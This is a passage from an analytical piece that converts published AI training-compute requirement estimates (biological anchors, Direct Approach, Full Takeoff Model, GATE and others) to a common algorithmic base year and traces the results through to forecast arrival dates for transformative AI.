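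But there is no sign that Davidson converted the figure or repeated the brain-based estimate for 2022. The tool's label probably just gives the year its simulation starts. As in the relabelling problem, an old number appears under a later year, but here the cause seems to be a copied figure rather than a new comparison with the brain.

A user who raises the rate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year should also lower the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^35. Leaving it at 10^36 delays the forecast arrival by about 11 months at the growth rate in the earlier example.

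## Converting the main estimates to 2023 algorithms

A base year for each requirement and a range of rates of algorithmic progress are enough to restate the published estimates in one unit. The converted figures below are new calculations that none of the forecasters published, so this section shows every step.

The calculation uses three rates of algorithmic progress:

- Slow: the compute needed halves every two years, or 0.15 OOM a year. Cotra assumed this rate for the anchor she weighted most heavily.
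- Middle: threefold a year, or 0.48 OOM, the central rate for 2020 to 2023.
- Fast: tenfold a year, or 1 OOM, which is a stress test rather than a likely value for those years.

For biological anchors, the steps are:

1. The requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, so the gap to 2023 is three years.
2. Three years of progress come to 0.45 OOM at the slow rate, 1.43 at the middle rate and 3 at the fast rate.
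3. The requirement is 10^35 FLOP, so its logarithm is 35. Subtracting the progress gives 34.55, 33.57 and 32.
4. Raising ten to those powers gives 3.5 × 10^34, 3.7 × 10^33 and 10^32 FLOP.

The same steps apply to the other estimates, with a gap of three years for the Full Takeoff Model and Kokotajlo and one year for the Direct Approach. Barnett's later estimate already assumes 2023 algorithms, so it stays at 10^32.

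### A base year for GATE

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Users set the effective compute needed to automate all work, and the model simulates investment, automation and growth. The default is 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3 × 10^36), within a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

The 10^36.5 requirement comes from Cotra's 2020 report and rests on evidence from that year. Nothing suggests that Epoch AI adjusted it for progress since then, so 2020 is a better base year than 2025. The model's software efficiency does equal 1 at the start of 2025, which, read literally, would make the requirement a figure for 2025 algorithms. Converting it to 2023 would then raise it.

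This mismatch is larger than the ones in the Direct Approach and the Full Takeoff Model. Software efficiency in *GATE* initially grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, which is about one doubling a year. Five years of progress at that rate amount to 1.5 OOM, so by the model's own assumptions, a 2020 requirement of 10^36.5 should have fallen to about 10^35 by 2025. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the requirement should have fallen to about 10^34.1.

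Nothing on the other side of the calculation offsets this. The model's starting value for the largest training run is 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP, which is the estimated physical compute of Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. That run would be much larger if measured with 2020 algorithms.

### The converted figures

| Estimate | Target | Published requirement (FLOP) | Base year | 2023, slow | 2023, middle | 2023, fast |
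|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Full automation | 3 × 10^36 | 2020 | 1.1 × 10^36 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Full Takeoff Model | AGI | 10^36 | 2020 | 3.5 × 10^35 | 3.7 × 10^34 | 10^33 |
| Biological anchors | TAI | 10^35 | 2020 | 3.5 × 10^34 | 3.7 × 10^33 | 10^32 |
| Direct Approach, adjusted | TAI | 10^32 | 2022 | 7 × 10^31 | 3.3 × 10^31 | 10^31 |
| Barnett, later estimate | TAI | 10^32 | 2023 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
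| Kokotajlo | AGI | 3 × 10^29 | 2020 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^26 |

The second digits are there only so readers can check the arithmetic. The published medians are rounded to the nearest order of magnitude or half order, and the Direct Approach figure could easily be off by a factor of ten.

At the fast rate of tenfold a year, Kokotajlo's requirement falls below the compute used for Grok 4, which isn't AGI. So either that rate is too fast for 2020 to 2023 or his requirement was too low.

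### Comparing the estimates in pairs

Biological anchors and Barnett's estimate are the most natural pair to compare, since both are about TAI and their base years are three years apart. The published figures differ by 3 OOM. After conversion, the gap is about 2.5 OOM at the slow rate, 1.6 at the middle rate and zero at the fast rate.

About half of this disagreement therefore seems to be a difference in units. The exact share is quite uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The remaining gap is 2.1 OOM at twofold a year and 0.7 OOM at sixfold. The two estimates agree completely at tenfold a year, but this has no special significance, because at any faster rate Cotra's estimate would be lower.

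The conversion factor may also depend on the size of the training run. If the saving grows or shrinks by 0.1 OOM for every tenfold increase in compute, starting from 10^23 FLOP, the middle-rate gap could be as small as 0.4 OOM or as large as 2.8 OOM, which is almost the same as the gap before conversion.

| Pair | Published gap (OOM) | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors and Barnett | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
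| Biological anchors and the Direct Approach | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Full Takeoff Model and Barnett | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Direct Approach and Barnett | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Kokotajlo and Barnett | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Kokotajlo and the Full Takeoff Model | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Conversion narrows the gap between two estimates if the older one is higher, at least until the two cross, and widens it if the older one is lower. Kokotajlo's estimate has an earlier base year than Barnett's and is already lower, so the gap between them grows from 2.5 to 4.0 OOM at the middle rate. In the published numbers, Barnett's estimate is about as far from Kokotajlo's as from Cotra's, but after conversion it is much closer to Cotra's.

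The Direct Approach and Barnett start with the same number but differ by half an order of magnitude after conversion at the middle rate. They differ only because the conversion uses 2022 as the Direct Approach's base year instead of its stated year, 2023.

Kokotajlo's and Davidson's estimates differ by 6.5 OOM. If both assume 2020 algorithms, converting them to 2023 algorithms leaves that gap unchanged at any rate of algorithmic progress. If Davidson's 10^36 is a 2022 figure, as the label on the interactive tool implies, the gap grows to 6.8 OOM at the slow rate, 7.5 at the middle rate and 8.5 at the fast rate. Only a conversion factor that depends on scale could bring the two estimates closer. If that factor changes by 0.1 OOM per OOM of compute, as before, the 6.5 OOM gap would become 5.9 or 7.2 OOM, depending on the direction of the change.

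### How much of the total spread disappears

Conversion changes the spread of all six estimates together very little. The table gives the range from lowest to highest and the sample standard deviation of the estimates' logarithms, both in OOM.

| Set of estimates | Measure | Published | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Range | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| All six | Standard deviation | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
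| Without Kokotajlo | Range | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Without Kokotajlo | Standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All six, using the stated years | Range | 7.0 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| All six, using the stated years | Standard deviation | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The range stays at 7 OOM because the estimates at its two ends, Kokotajlo's and the one in *GATE*, share a base year. The standard deviation falls by 3% at the slow rate of progress, 7% at the middle rate and 8% at the fast rate. The largest reduction possible at any rate is about 9%, at roughly sevenfold a year.

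This limit arises because four of the six estimates assume 2020 algorithms. Conversion subtracts the same amount from each of those four, so their standard deviation stays at 3.2 OOM. Conversion can only move them as a group towards the two newer estimates.

Kokotajlo's estimate makes a big difference to the result. Without it, conversion removes 9% of the standard deviation at the slow rate, 28% at the middle rate and 55% at the fast rate. One reason to leave it out is that he explained his number much less than the others explained theirs. But his is the only one of the six far below 10^32, and dropping the most extreme estimate can make forecasters seem to agree more than they do.

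The six estimates are also not independent. Davidson and Epoch AI both took their high requirements from Cotra's work, and Kokotajlo put his own number into her framework. The Direct Approach and Barnett's estimate rely on the same scaling law. Taking only the original estimate from each family leaves biological anchors and the Direct Approach. Conversion at the middle rate reduces the gap between them from 3 OOM to 2, or by about a third.

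The last two rows of the table use the labelled years, which are 2022 for the Full Takeoff Model, 2023 for the Direct Approach and 2025 for *GATE*. With these years, conversion increases the disagreement between the estimates, mainly because *GATE*'s requirement, already the highest, rises from 10^36.5 to about 10^37.5 at the middle rate. (The exact rise depends on which point in each year is used, since the start of 2025 is only about a year after the end of 2023.) A forecaster who trusted the labels would conclude that the disagreement was worse than it had looked, but much of the increase came from labelling older estimates with newer years.

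### The spread inside a single estimate

Each of the six figures is the middle of a wide distribution, and most of these distributions are wider than the gaps between the figures. Assuming 2020 algorithms, the medians of Cotra's anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. That 13 OOM range is nearly twice the range of the six published estimates.

Comparing standard deviations is fairer because it accounts for how little weight she puts on the extremes. Using her weights, and ignoring the 10% she reserves for requirements above every anchor, the six anchor medians have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM, compared with 2.8 OOM for the six published estimates. The 3.5 OOM figure also understates her uncertainty, since each anchor is itself a wide distribution. Barnett gives his own estimate a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. The biological anchors estimate is 3 OOM higher than his, so it is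 only about one standard deviation away even before conversion.

A forecaster who is unsure which of the six estimates to believe might give each a standard deviation of 3 OOM and mix them with equal weights. The mixture has a standard deviation of 3.9 OOM with the published medians and 3.8 OOM with the medians converted at the middle rate. The conversion lowers the centre of the mixture by about 1 OOM but barely changes the overall uncertainty.

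Evidence about the anchors could reduce the spread much more. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, which counts against the short-horizon anchor. It also argues that AGI probably won't need horizons of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. According to the post, keeping only the anchor with horizons of hours to days would hardly change the model's estimates, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

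That is true of the median, but the spread would change a lot. A forecaster who accepted the argument could drop both the short- and long-horizon anchors, whose medians are 7 OOM apart. No plausible rate of algorithmic progress over three years would change the spread by a comparable amount.

### What the remaining differences consist of

After conversion to 2023, the estimates still differ for at least four reasons:

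- Horizon length: the anchors for short and long horizons assume the same size of model and the same data rule, but one has a median of 10^31 FLOP and the other 10^38.
- Model size: the genome anchor assumes far fewer parameters than the long-horizon anchor, and its median is 4.5 OOM lower despite slightly longer horizons.
- Upper bound or central estimate: the Direct Approach gives about 10^34 FLOP as a soft upper bound, but only about 10^32 after Epoch AI's adjustments.
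- TAI or AGI: Davidson added 1 OOM to Cotra's median because automating all cognitive tasks is harder than having a transformative impact.

Horizon length is probably the most important factor. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that different intuitions about how to average over short and long horizons were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about timelines.

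She illustrates the problem with a simple model. A fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the rest goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to horizons of about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and about 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The training requirement is proportional to the horizon, so choosing 0.2 instead of 0.8 raises it by a factor of roughly 150,000, or 5.2 OOM. Even the fast rate of algorithmic progress accounts for only 3 OOM between 2020 and 2023.

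Model size matters less, but it is also very uncertain. Cotra thought that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second might have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, depending on how often it uses each one. Under her data rule, that 4 OOM range in parameters gives a range of about 3.2 OOM in training compute.

#### Upper bounds

Most of the remaining difference between biological anchors and the Direct Approach may come from comparing a central estimate with an upper bound. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) presented the Direct Approach from the start as a way to find an upper bound, and Epoch AI later lowered the result for that reason.

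Cotra's approach is similar. In its summary of her framework, Epoch AI describes training a single huge model as an unusually brute-force way to reach TAI, and suggests the resulting date could be seen as a soft upper bound. But unlike Epoch AI's own distribution, hers has not been compressed towards the largest existing training run.

The gap of 2 OOM disappears when the two estimates are compared before that adjustment. At the middle rate, the Direct Approach's 10^34 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^33 with 2023 algorithms, and the biological anchors estimate becomes 3.7 × 10^33. The close match is partly luck, because the 10^34 is a rough reconstruction from central inputs and could be off by more than an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between the two methods comes from what Epoch AI did after the main calculation.

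#### Matching the assumptions

The agreement looks weaker when the horizon lengths also match. The Direct Approach assumes a model that learns by predicting the next token and so gets constant feedback. This resembles Cotra's short-horizon anchor, whose median of 10^31 FLOP becomes 3.7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The unadjusted Direct Approach estimate is about 4 OOM higher than that, and even the adjusted estimate is about 2 OOM higher.

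The two methods therefore agree on the total partly because their differences offset each other. Cotra's median is high because she thinks training may need feedback over hours or days. The Direct Approach's estimate is high because it requires that an expert find it very hard to tell the model's writing from a scientist's. Converting the base year doesn't change either assumption.

#### Different targets

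Davidson started from Cotra's median and added an order of magnitude, so without that addition his requirement equals hers at every rate. The distinction between AGI and TAI as targets is also blurred, since Davidson points out that biological anchors can be used to forecast both.

*GATE* lets an AI system make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each task. In one example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP matches the capability of one trained with 10^31 if it can use 100 times as much computation when it runs. A training run can therefore be a tenth of the requirement and still be enough. Davidson's 10^36 doesn't include this trade-off, so the two figures aren't quite estimates of the same quantity, even with the same algorithms.

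### Published comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a conversion like this one for the whole set of estimates. The best-known comparison of AI timelines, a review that Epoch AI published in January 2023, covers ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from human judgement. It compares their dates for TAI or AGI but does not convert any training requirements.

There would have been little to convert, because only one of the five models, biological anchors, works from the compute needed to train TAI. The others use inputs such as the history of economic growth, the number of insights AI still needs, or the feasibility of emulating a brain. The review came out before the Direct Approach and Barnett's estimates, and it leaves out Kokotajlo's forecast on the grounds that he had explained it less fully.

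The review does support the point about spread within a single estimate, giving the full range of requirements in biological anchors as 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, or 28 OOM. Epoch AI's staff still found biological anchors the most convincing of the five models and gave it half the total weight.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions by skilled forecasters in a tournament on existential risk. The predictions provided new values for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but the tournament had no question about the training requirement. The comparison therefore keeps Cotra's 2020 distribution for the requirement and can't show how much people disagree about it.

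The closest thing to a published conversion is the informal reply in which Barnett counted one year of progress as about a factor of two. He suggested entering 10^33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms into the Full Takeoff Model's tool to see what it would predict. Multiplying his estimate of 10^32 FLOP for TAI with 2023 algorithms by two for the year of progress, and by ten for the tool's higher AGI requirement, would give 2 × 10^33, so his suggested figure rounds away the factor of two. That hardly matters for a single year, but the same rate gives a factor of eight over the three years between his estimate and Cotra's.

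## Following converted requirements through to arrival dates

To get from a converted requirement to an arrival date, a forecaster also has to project how fast effective compute will grow. Algorithmic progress is part of that growth, so the forecaster uses its rate twice, first to convert the requirement from its base year and then to project growth afterwards. Changing the rate in only one of these steps makes the forecast inconsistent.

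### The two jobs of the rate

Let T be the requirement with the algorithms of year a, and C the largest affordable run, in physical FLOP, in a later year b. The wait after year b is then

years = (log10 T − r₁(b − a) − log10 C) / (p + r₂)

Here r₁ is the rate of algorithmic progress between a and b, r₂ is the rate after b, and p is the growth in physical compute, all in OOM per year.

The table applies this to the biological anchors requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The assumed affordable run is 10^25 physical FLOP in 2023 and grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten reports. The table uses two rates of algorithmic progress, the one Davidson assumes and the measured one.

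| Rate from 2020 to 2023 | Rate after 2023 | Gap in 2023 | TAI affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 9.7 OOM | Mid-2037 |
| Threefold | 1.3-fold | 8.6 OOM | Late 2035 |
| 1.3-fold | Threefold | 9.7 OOM | Early 2032 |
| Threefold | Threefold | 8.6 OOM | Early 2031 |

Updating only the conversion brings the arrival date forward by about a year and a half, while updating only the later growth brings it forward by five years. Updating the growth has the larger effect because the conversion covers three years and the growth covers the whole period until arrival.

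Someone who expects progress to slow sharply after 2023 could defend using different rates for the two jobs, as in the second row. It's a problem when the rates differ by accident, as they did when Barnett tried Davidson's tool. His conversion from 2023 to 2022 FLOP assumed twofold progress a year, but the algorithms in the tool improve only 1.3-fold a year. Another forecaster pointed out that someone who believes in twofold progress should also raise the tool's "returns to software" setting (the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double) from 1.25 to about 3.5, and estimated that this would bring the tool's dates forward by about three years.

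### Crox's revision of the Full Takeoff Model

John Crox's 2025 revision of Davidson's model is close to a natural experiment because he changed the growth rates and the requirement both separately and together.

With Davidson's original settings, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Crox raised this to about 12-fold, using Epoch AI's figures of four- to fivefold for physical compute and threefold for algorithms. The tool has no direct setting for algorithmic progress, so he left the returns to software at 1.25 and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, both assuming 2022 algorithms.

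| Date of full automation | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the total change to faster growth. That is true if growth changes first, since it then accounts for five or six of the 11 to 12 years. If the requirement changes first, faster growth saves only another three or four years. The order matters because faster growth saves more time when the requirement is higher. Averaging the two orders attributes roughly 60% of the change to the requirement and 40% to growth.

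In Crox's runs of Davidson's model, better growth data bring the AGI date only to late 2034. The 2030 figure is his average over several scenarios, and it also depends on the lower requirement. These results complicate Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought biological anchors very close.

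### Where the lower requirement came from

The cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 comes from a new estimate, which Crox based on what 2024 models could do, not from a change of base year. He needed the base-year arithmetic only to express those models' compute in the tool's unit.

He put the training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3 × 10^25 physical FLOP and converted it to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This conversion is reasonable, because the factor of 17 corresponds to about two and a half years of threefold annual progress, which is the time from the start of 2022 to the model's release in July 2024. Subtracting 2022 from 2024 would instead give two years, a factor of nine and a result of 2.7 × 10^26. With growth of 12-fold a year, that difference changes the arrival date by about three months.

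Crox also estimated about 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's o1 and 5 × 10^26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same unit. These two estimates are much less certain because he inferred the models' sizes from the prices customers pay. He then used 10^27 FLOP as the level for late 2024.

The remaining step uses Davidson's estimates that going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes 2 OOM more effective compute, and that reaching 100% takes another 4 OOM. Crox guessed that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts full automation about 5.4 OOM away, which gives a requirement of 2.5 × 10^32, close to the figure he used.

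The 2.5% figure is a judgement. Crox cites METR's finding that late-2024 models scored about as well on research engineering tasks as people given roughly four hours, but there is no conversion from that result to a share of tasks. The requirement is only moderately sensitive to this guess. By the same interpolation, 1% would give 10^33 and 10% would give 3 × 10^31. The distance between partial and full automation is a larger source of uncertainty, because Davidson considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOM plausible for going from 20% to 100%.

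### What an order of magnitude costs in years

Alexander puts so much weight on growth rates because they can move the arrival date by about a decade for the same compute requirement. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 12 OOM above the 10^23 that GPT-3 used in 2020. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth that he attributes to Cotra and Davidson, but about 12 years at the observed 10.7-fold.

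His 3.6-fold figure is uncertain, because he gives the same number for the observed growth in physical compute alone, and Crox puts Davidson's original forecast of growth in effective compute at only 2.5-fold. If the forecast was 2.5-fold, slow algorithmic progress explains a little over half of the shortfall instead of three quarters, and physical compute explains the rest.

Growth also won't stay constant. Davidson's model limits the share of the world's computing power that one training run can use. At his original settings the largest run hits that limit around 2029, and its physical compute then grows only about 25% a year. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, each further OOM takes almost five years, ignoring any help from AI. If they improve 12-fold a year, it takes 11 months.

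This limit probably explains why cutting the requirement by 3.7 OOM saved six years in Crox's faster-growth runs, when steady 12-fold annual growth would save only about three and a half. The higher requirement pushes the last part of the growth into the slow period. Crox expects physical compute to keep its current pace only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. If one forecaster's requirement is met before such a slowdown and another's after it, their dates could differ by much more than their requirements suggest.

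### Feedback from automation

Biological anchors and Davidson's model use the same distribution of requirements, but their median dates for AGI are 2053 and 2043, respectively. Davidson lists three reasons for his earlier date: a higher limit on spending, faster progress as AI automates research, and the option of using huge amounts of compute at runtime in place of some training.

The effect of automation can be larger than that difference. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an Epoch AI essay by Barnett, reports that the default run of Davidson's model reaches full automation around 2040, and that switching off the effects of partial automation delays this to 2053. In Davidson's own breakdown, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five once AI contributes to research and economic growth.

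Most of the speed-up comes near the end. In Crox's central run, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about 10 OOM in 2028 and 2029, so an extra OOM in the requirement then delays arrival by only a couple of months. The tool probably exaggerates the speed-up, since it seems to train each new model instantly, while real companies need months.

Feedback from AI-driven research matters more when ordinary growth falls further short of the requirement. Crox estimates that it brings full automation forward by only one or two years in his central scenario. His conservative scenario has a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, hardware growth of just 3 OOM between GPT-4 and 2035, and algorithms that improve 1.5-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 3 × 10^25 FLOP, this growth gives about 6 × 10^30 effective FLOP in 2035, some 4 OOM short. The scenario still reaches full automation around 2036 because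 AI-driven research closes the gap in about a year. If the feedback were weaker, the same requirement would imply a much later date.

### Similar requirements, very different probabilities

A compute requirement can leave the arrival date very uncertain, as a 2023 discussion of Barnett's essay shows. He centred his requirement on 10^32 FLOP and at first gave TAI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. Another forecaster noted that an aggressive scenario in Davidson's tool, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, gave a 28% chance, and doubted that one order of magnitude could explain the difference.

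Matching the units and targets widens the gap in requirements. In the tool's terms, Barnett's figure is about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude above the scenario's median. This gap could explain a few years' delay.

Barnett attributed most of the difference to other factors. The tool leaves out regulation, war, deliberate delays and the chance that the model itself is wrong, and he thought unimpressive robots would add about four years. The other forecaster replied that there was surely at least a 20% chance of no significant delay. 20% of 28% is 5.6%, nearly three times Barnett's figure, and model uncertainty should if anything raise such a low number.

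Barnett conceded that 3% to 6% would have been more reasonable and raised his forecast to 5%. The final version of Epoch AI's essay gives 18%, nine times his original forecast, with a median of 2045. His compute requirement stayed at 10^32. He explained the increase from 5% to 18% mostly as a compromise in drawing the curve, because the plotting tool couldn't show a steep rise after 2026 without adding too much probability before 2027. He had also become more optimistic about how fast companies could scale up hardware.

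Epoch AI's Direct Approach model also has roughly the same requirement, and it gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, with a median of 2029. The model has no feedback from automation, so its early date comes from extrapolating past growth without delays. In October 2023 Epoch AI also raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. That adds about 0.26 OOM a year, over half as much as threefold annual algorithmic progress.

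### Superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's own update

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* offers a cleaner test because it leaves Cotra's requirements unchanged. The new inputs come from the tournament's superforecasters, who have an excellent record on earlier questions.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
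| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their median arrival date is still 40 years later than hers. Their forecast of algorithmic progress adds about 0.04 OOM a year compared with her two-year halving time, while their slower growth in spending and slower fall in prices subtract about 0.13 OOM a year. Spending was the largest single cause of the difference.

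The superforecasters' spending forecast was also too low almost immediately, since they expected the largest run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024 and Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at about $61 million. The tournament also asked about progress on image recognition and the retail price of chips, which aren't quite the quantities Cotra was forecasting. The late median is therefore weak evidence about when TAI will arrive, though good evidence of how sensitive the model is.

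The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. So even people who supply the growth rates may not accept that TAI will arrive once the required compute is affordable.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, for reasons that had more to do with the compute requirement. Her top-ranked reason was a lower bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, which called for a smaller model and shorter horizons. She also gave more weight to simply scaling up language models. Her other reasons included rising research investment and the tenfold correction to computing power per dollar. At 3.6-fold annual growth,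 that correction shifts the arrival date by a little under two years. She didn't say how many years each of the other reasons contributed.

Expectations about spending still shaped her new forecast. It implied a nearly 4% chance of TAI in each year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% a year until 2050. When readers questioned the sudden drop, she replied that spending couldn't keep growing at its current rate, and that the chance of reaching a new threshold each year would fall as growth slowed.

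### The same growth for every requirement

To isolate the effect of the requirements, the next table applies the same growth to all of them. It uses the requirements converted to 2023 algorithms at threefold a year, starts from 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and applies each of Alexander's two growth rates. The years shown are when a run of the required size becomes affordable under these assumptions, not predictions. The last column gives the forecasters' own medians, where they published one.

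| Estimate | 10.7-fold growth | 3.6-fold growth | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | 2028 | – |
| Direct Approach | 2029 | 2034 | 2029 |
| Barnett | 2029 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Biological anchors | 2031 | 2038 | 2053 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2032 | 2040 | 2043 |
| *GATE* | 2032 | 2041 | – |

The four published median dates span 24 years. Applying the same growth to all four requirements produces dates only about three years apart at the faster rate and five and a half years apart at the slower one. By this measure, differences in requirements account for between an eighth and a quarter of the disagreement over dates, and growth, spending limits, feedback and expected delays account for the rest. Including Kokotajlo's much lower requirement would raise that share, because it widens the range to seven years at the faster rate and almost 13 at the slower one.

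The dates also fall in a different order from the requirements. Barnett has a lower requirement than Davidson but a later median, because he allows for delays that Davidson's model leaves out. Biological anchors has the latest median of the four, although Davidson's requirement for AGI is ten times higher. In Biological anchors, growth slows as spending approaches a ceiling, and no feedback offsets the slowdown.

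Crox's 60% for the requirement is higher because he replaced Davidson's number with one 3.7 OOM lower, a bigger change than the 3 OOM that separate these four estimates after conversion. Converting the base year adds nothing to either share. A consistent conversion doesn't change any forecaster's date, so the 1.4 OOM it removes between the biological anchors and Barnett estimates did not contribute to the difference in their dates.

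## Using a named model instead of a past year as the reference

Crox based his requirement on what the models of 2024 could do, then converted it to 2022 FLOP because Davidson's tool takes inputs in that unit. A forecaster could instead state the requirement relative to a named model, writing "4 OOM of effective compute above Grok 4" rather than "10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms". The named model's training methods count as efficiency 1, so 1 OOM above it means the performance developers would get from the same methods with ten times the compute.

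Using a named model as the reference removes most of the dispute over what "2020 algorithms" means. Forecasters don't have to decide whether the phrase covers private methods, because the developer trained the model with a specific set of methods, and anyone with access can test the model. Scaling the model up is still hypothetical, so the forecaster still has to state how much retuning is allowed.

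The forecaster still needs a rate of algorithmic progress. Two people who use different reference models can compare their figures only if they know how far apart the models are, and part of that gap comes from better algorithms.

### From a model to a year and back

Suppose a developer trained model X in year x with P physical FLOP, and the requirement is N OOM above it. With the algorithms of year a, the requirement is

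T_a = P × 10^(N + r(x − a))

where r is again the rate of progress in OOM a year. The reverse conversion is

N = log10(T_a / P) − r(x − a)

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so a requirement 4 OOM above Grok 4 is 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. At threefold progress a year, that becomes 4.5 × 10^31 with 2023 algorithms and 1.2 × 10^33 with 2020 algorithms. The biological anchors requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is 8.3 OOM above Grok 4's physical compute. Subtracting 2.4 OOM for five years of progress puts it 5.9 OOM above Grok 4 with 2025 algorithms.

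| Requirement | OOM above Grok 4 at twofold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (10^35, 2020 algorithms) | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Barnett, later estimate (10^32, 2023 algorithms) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Kokotajlo (3 × 10^29, 2020 algorithms) | 1.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

These conversions assume that Grok 4's methods were typical of 2025. If other developers could have matched Grok 4 with half the compute, each distance in the table should be 0.3 OOM larger. A forecaster who directly estimates the distance above Grok 4 doesn't need this assumption until someone converts the estimate to a base year.

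The same arithmetic can compare requirements stated relative to different models. If one forecaster puts the requirement 6 OOM above GPT-4 and another puts it 4 OOM above Grok 4, which forecaster is more pessimistic depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Grok 4 used about 17 times GPT-4's 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.2 OOM more, and came two years later. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the models are 2.2 OOM apart in effective compute, so the first requirement is 3.8 OOM above Grok 4, slightly below the second. If it is twofold a year, the first requirement is 4.2 OOM above Grok 4, slightly above the second.

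### The AI Futures Model

A forecaster also needs to estimate N. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, uses METR's time horizon to estimate its distance. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

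The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so good at coding that the leading developer would give up its human programmers before it gave up the AI. The original version of the model finds the requirement as follows:

1. METR's data show how the time horizon has grown with release date.
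2. A simulation in which humans do all the research converts each date into an amount of effective compute.
3. The forecaster extends the resulting curve until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
4. A second simulation lets AI speed up research, which brings forward the date when effective compute reaches the requirement.

The reference point is therefore the trend through existing models, rather than the brain or one year's algorithms. The model's developers thought that by 2025 benchmark trends had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. They still thought the older method had a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had used it in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

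The distance is still partly a guess, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

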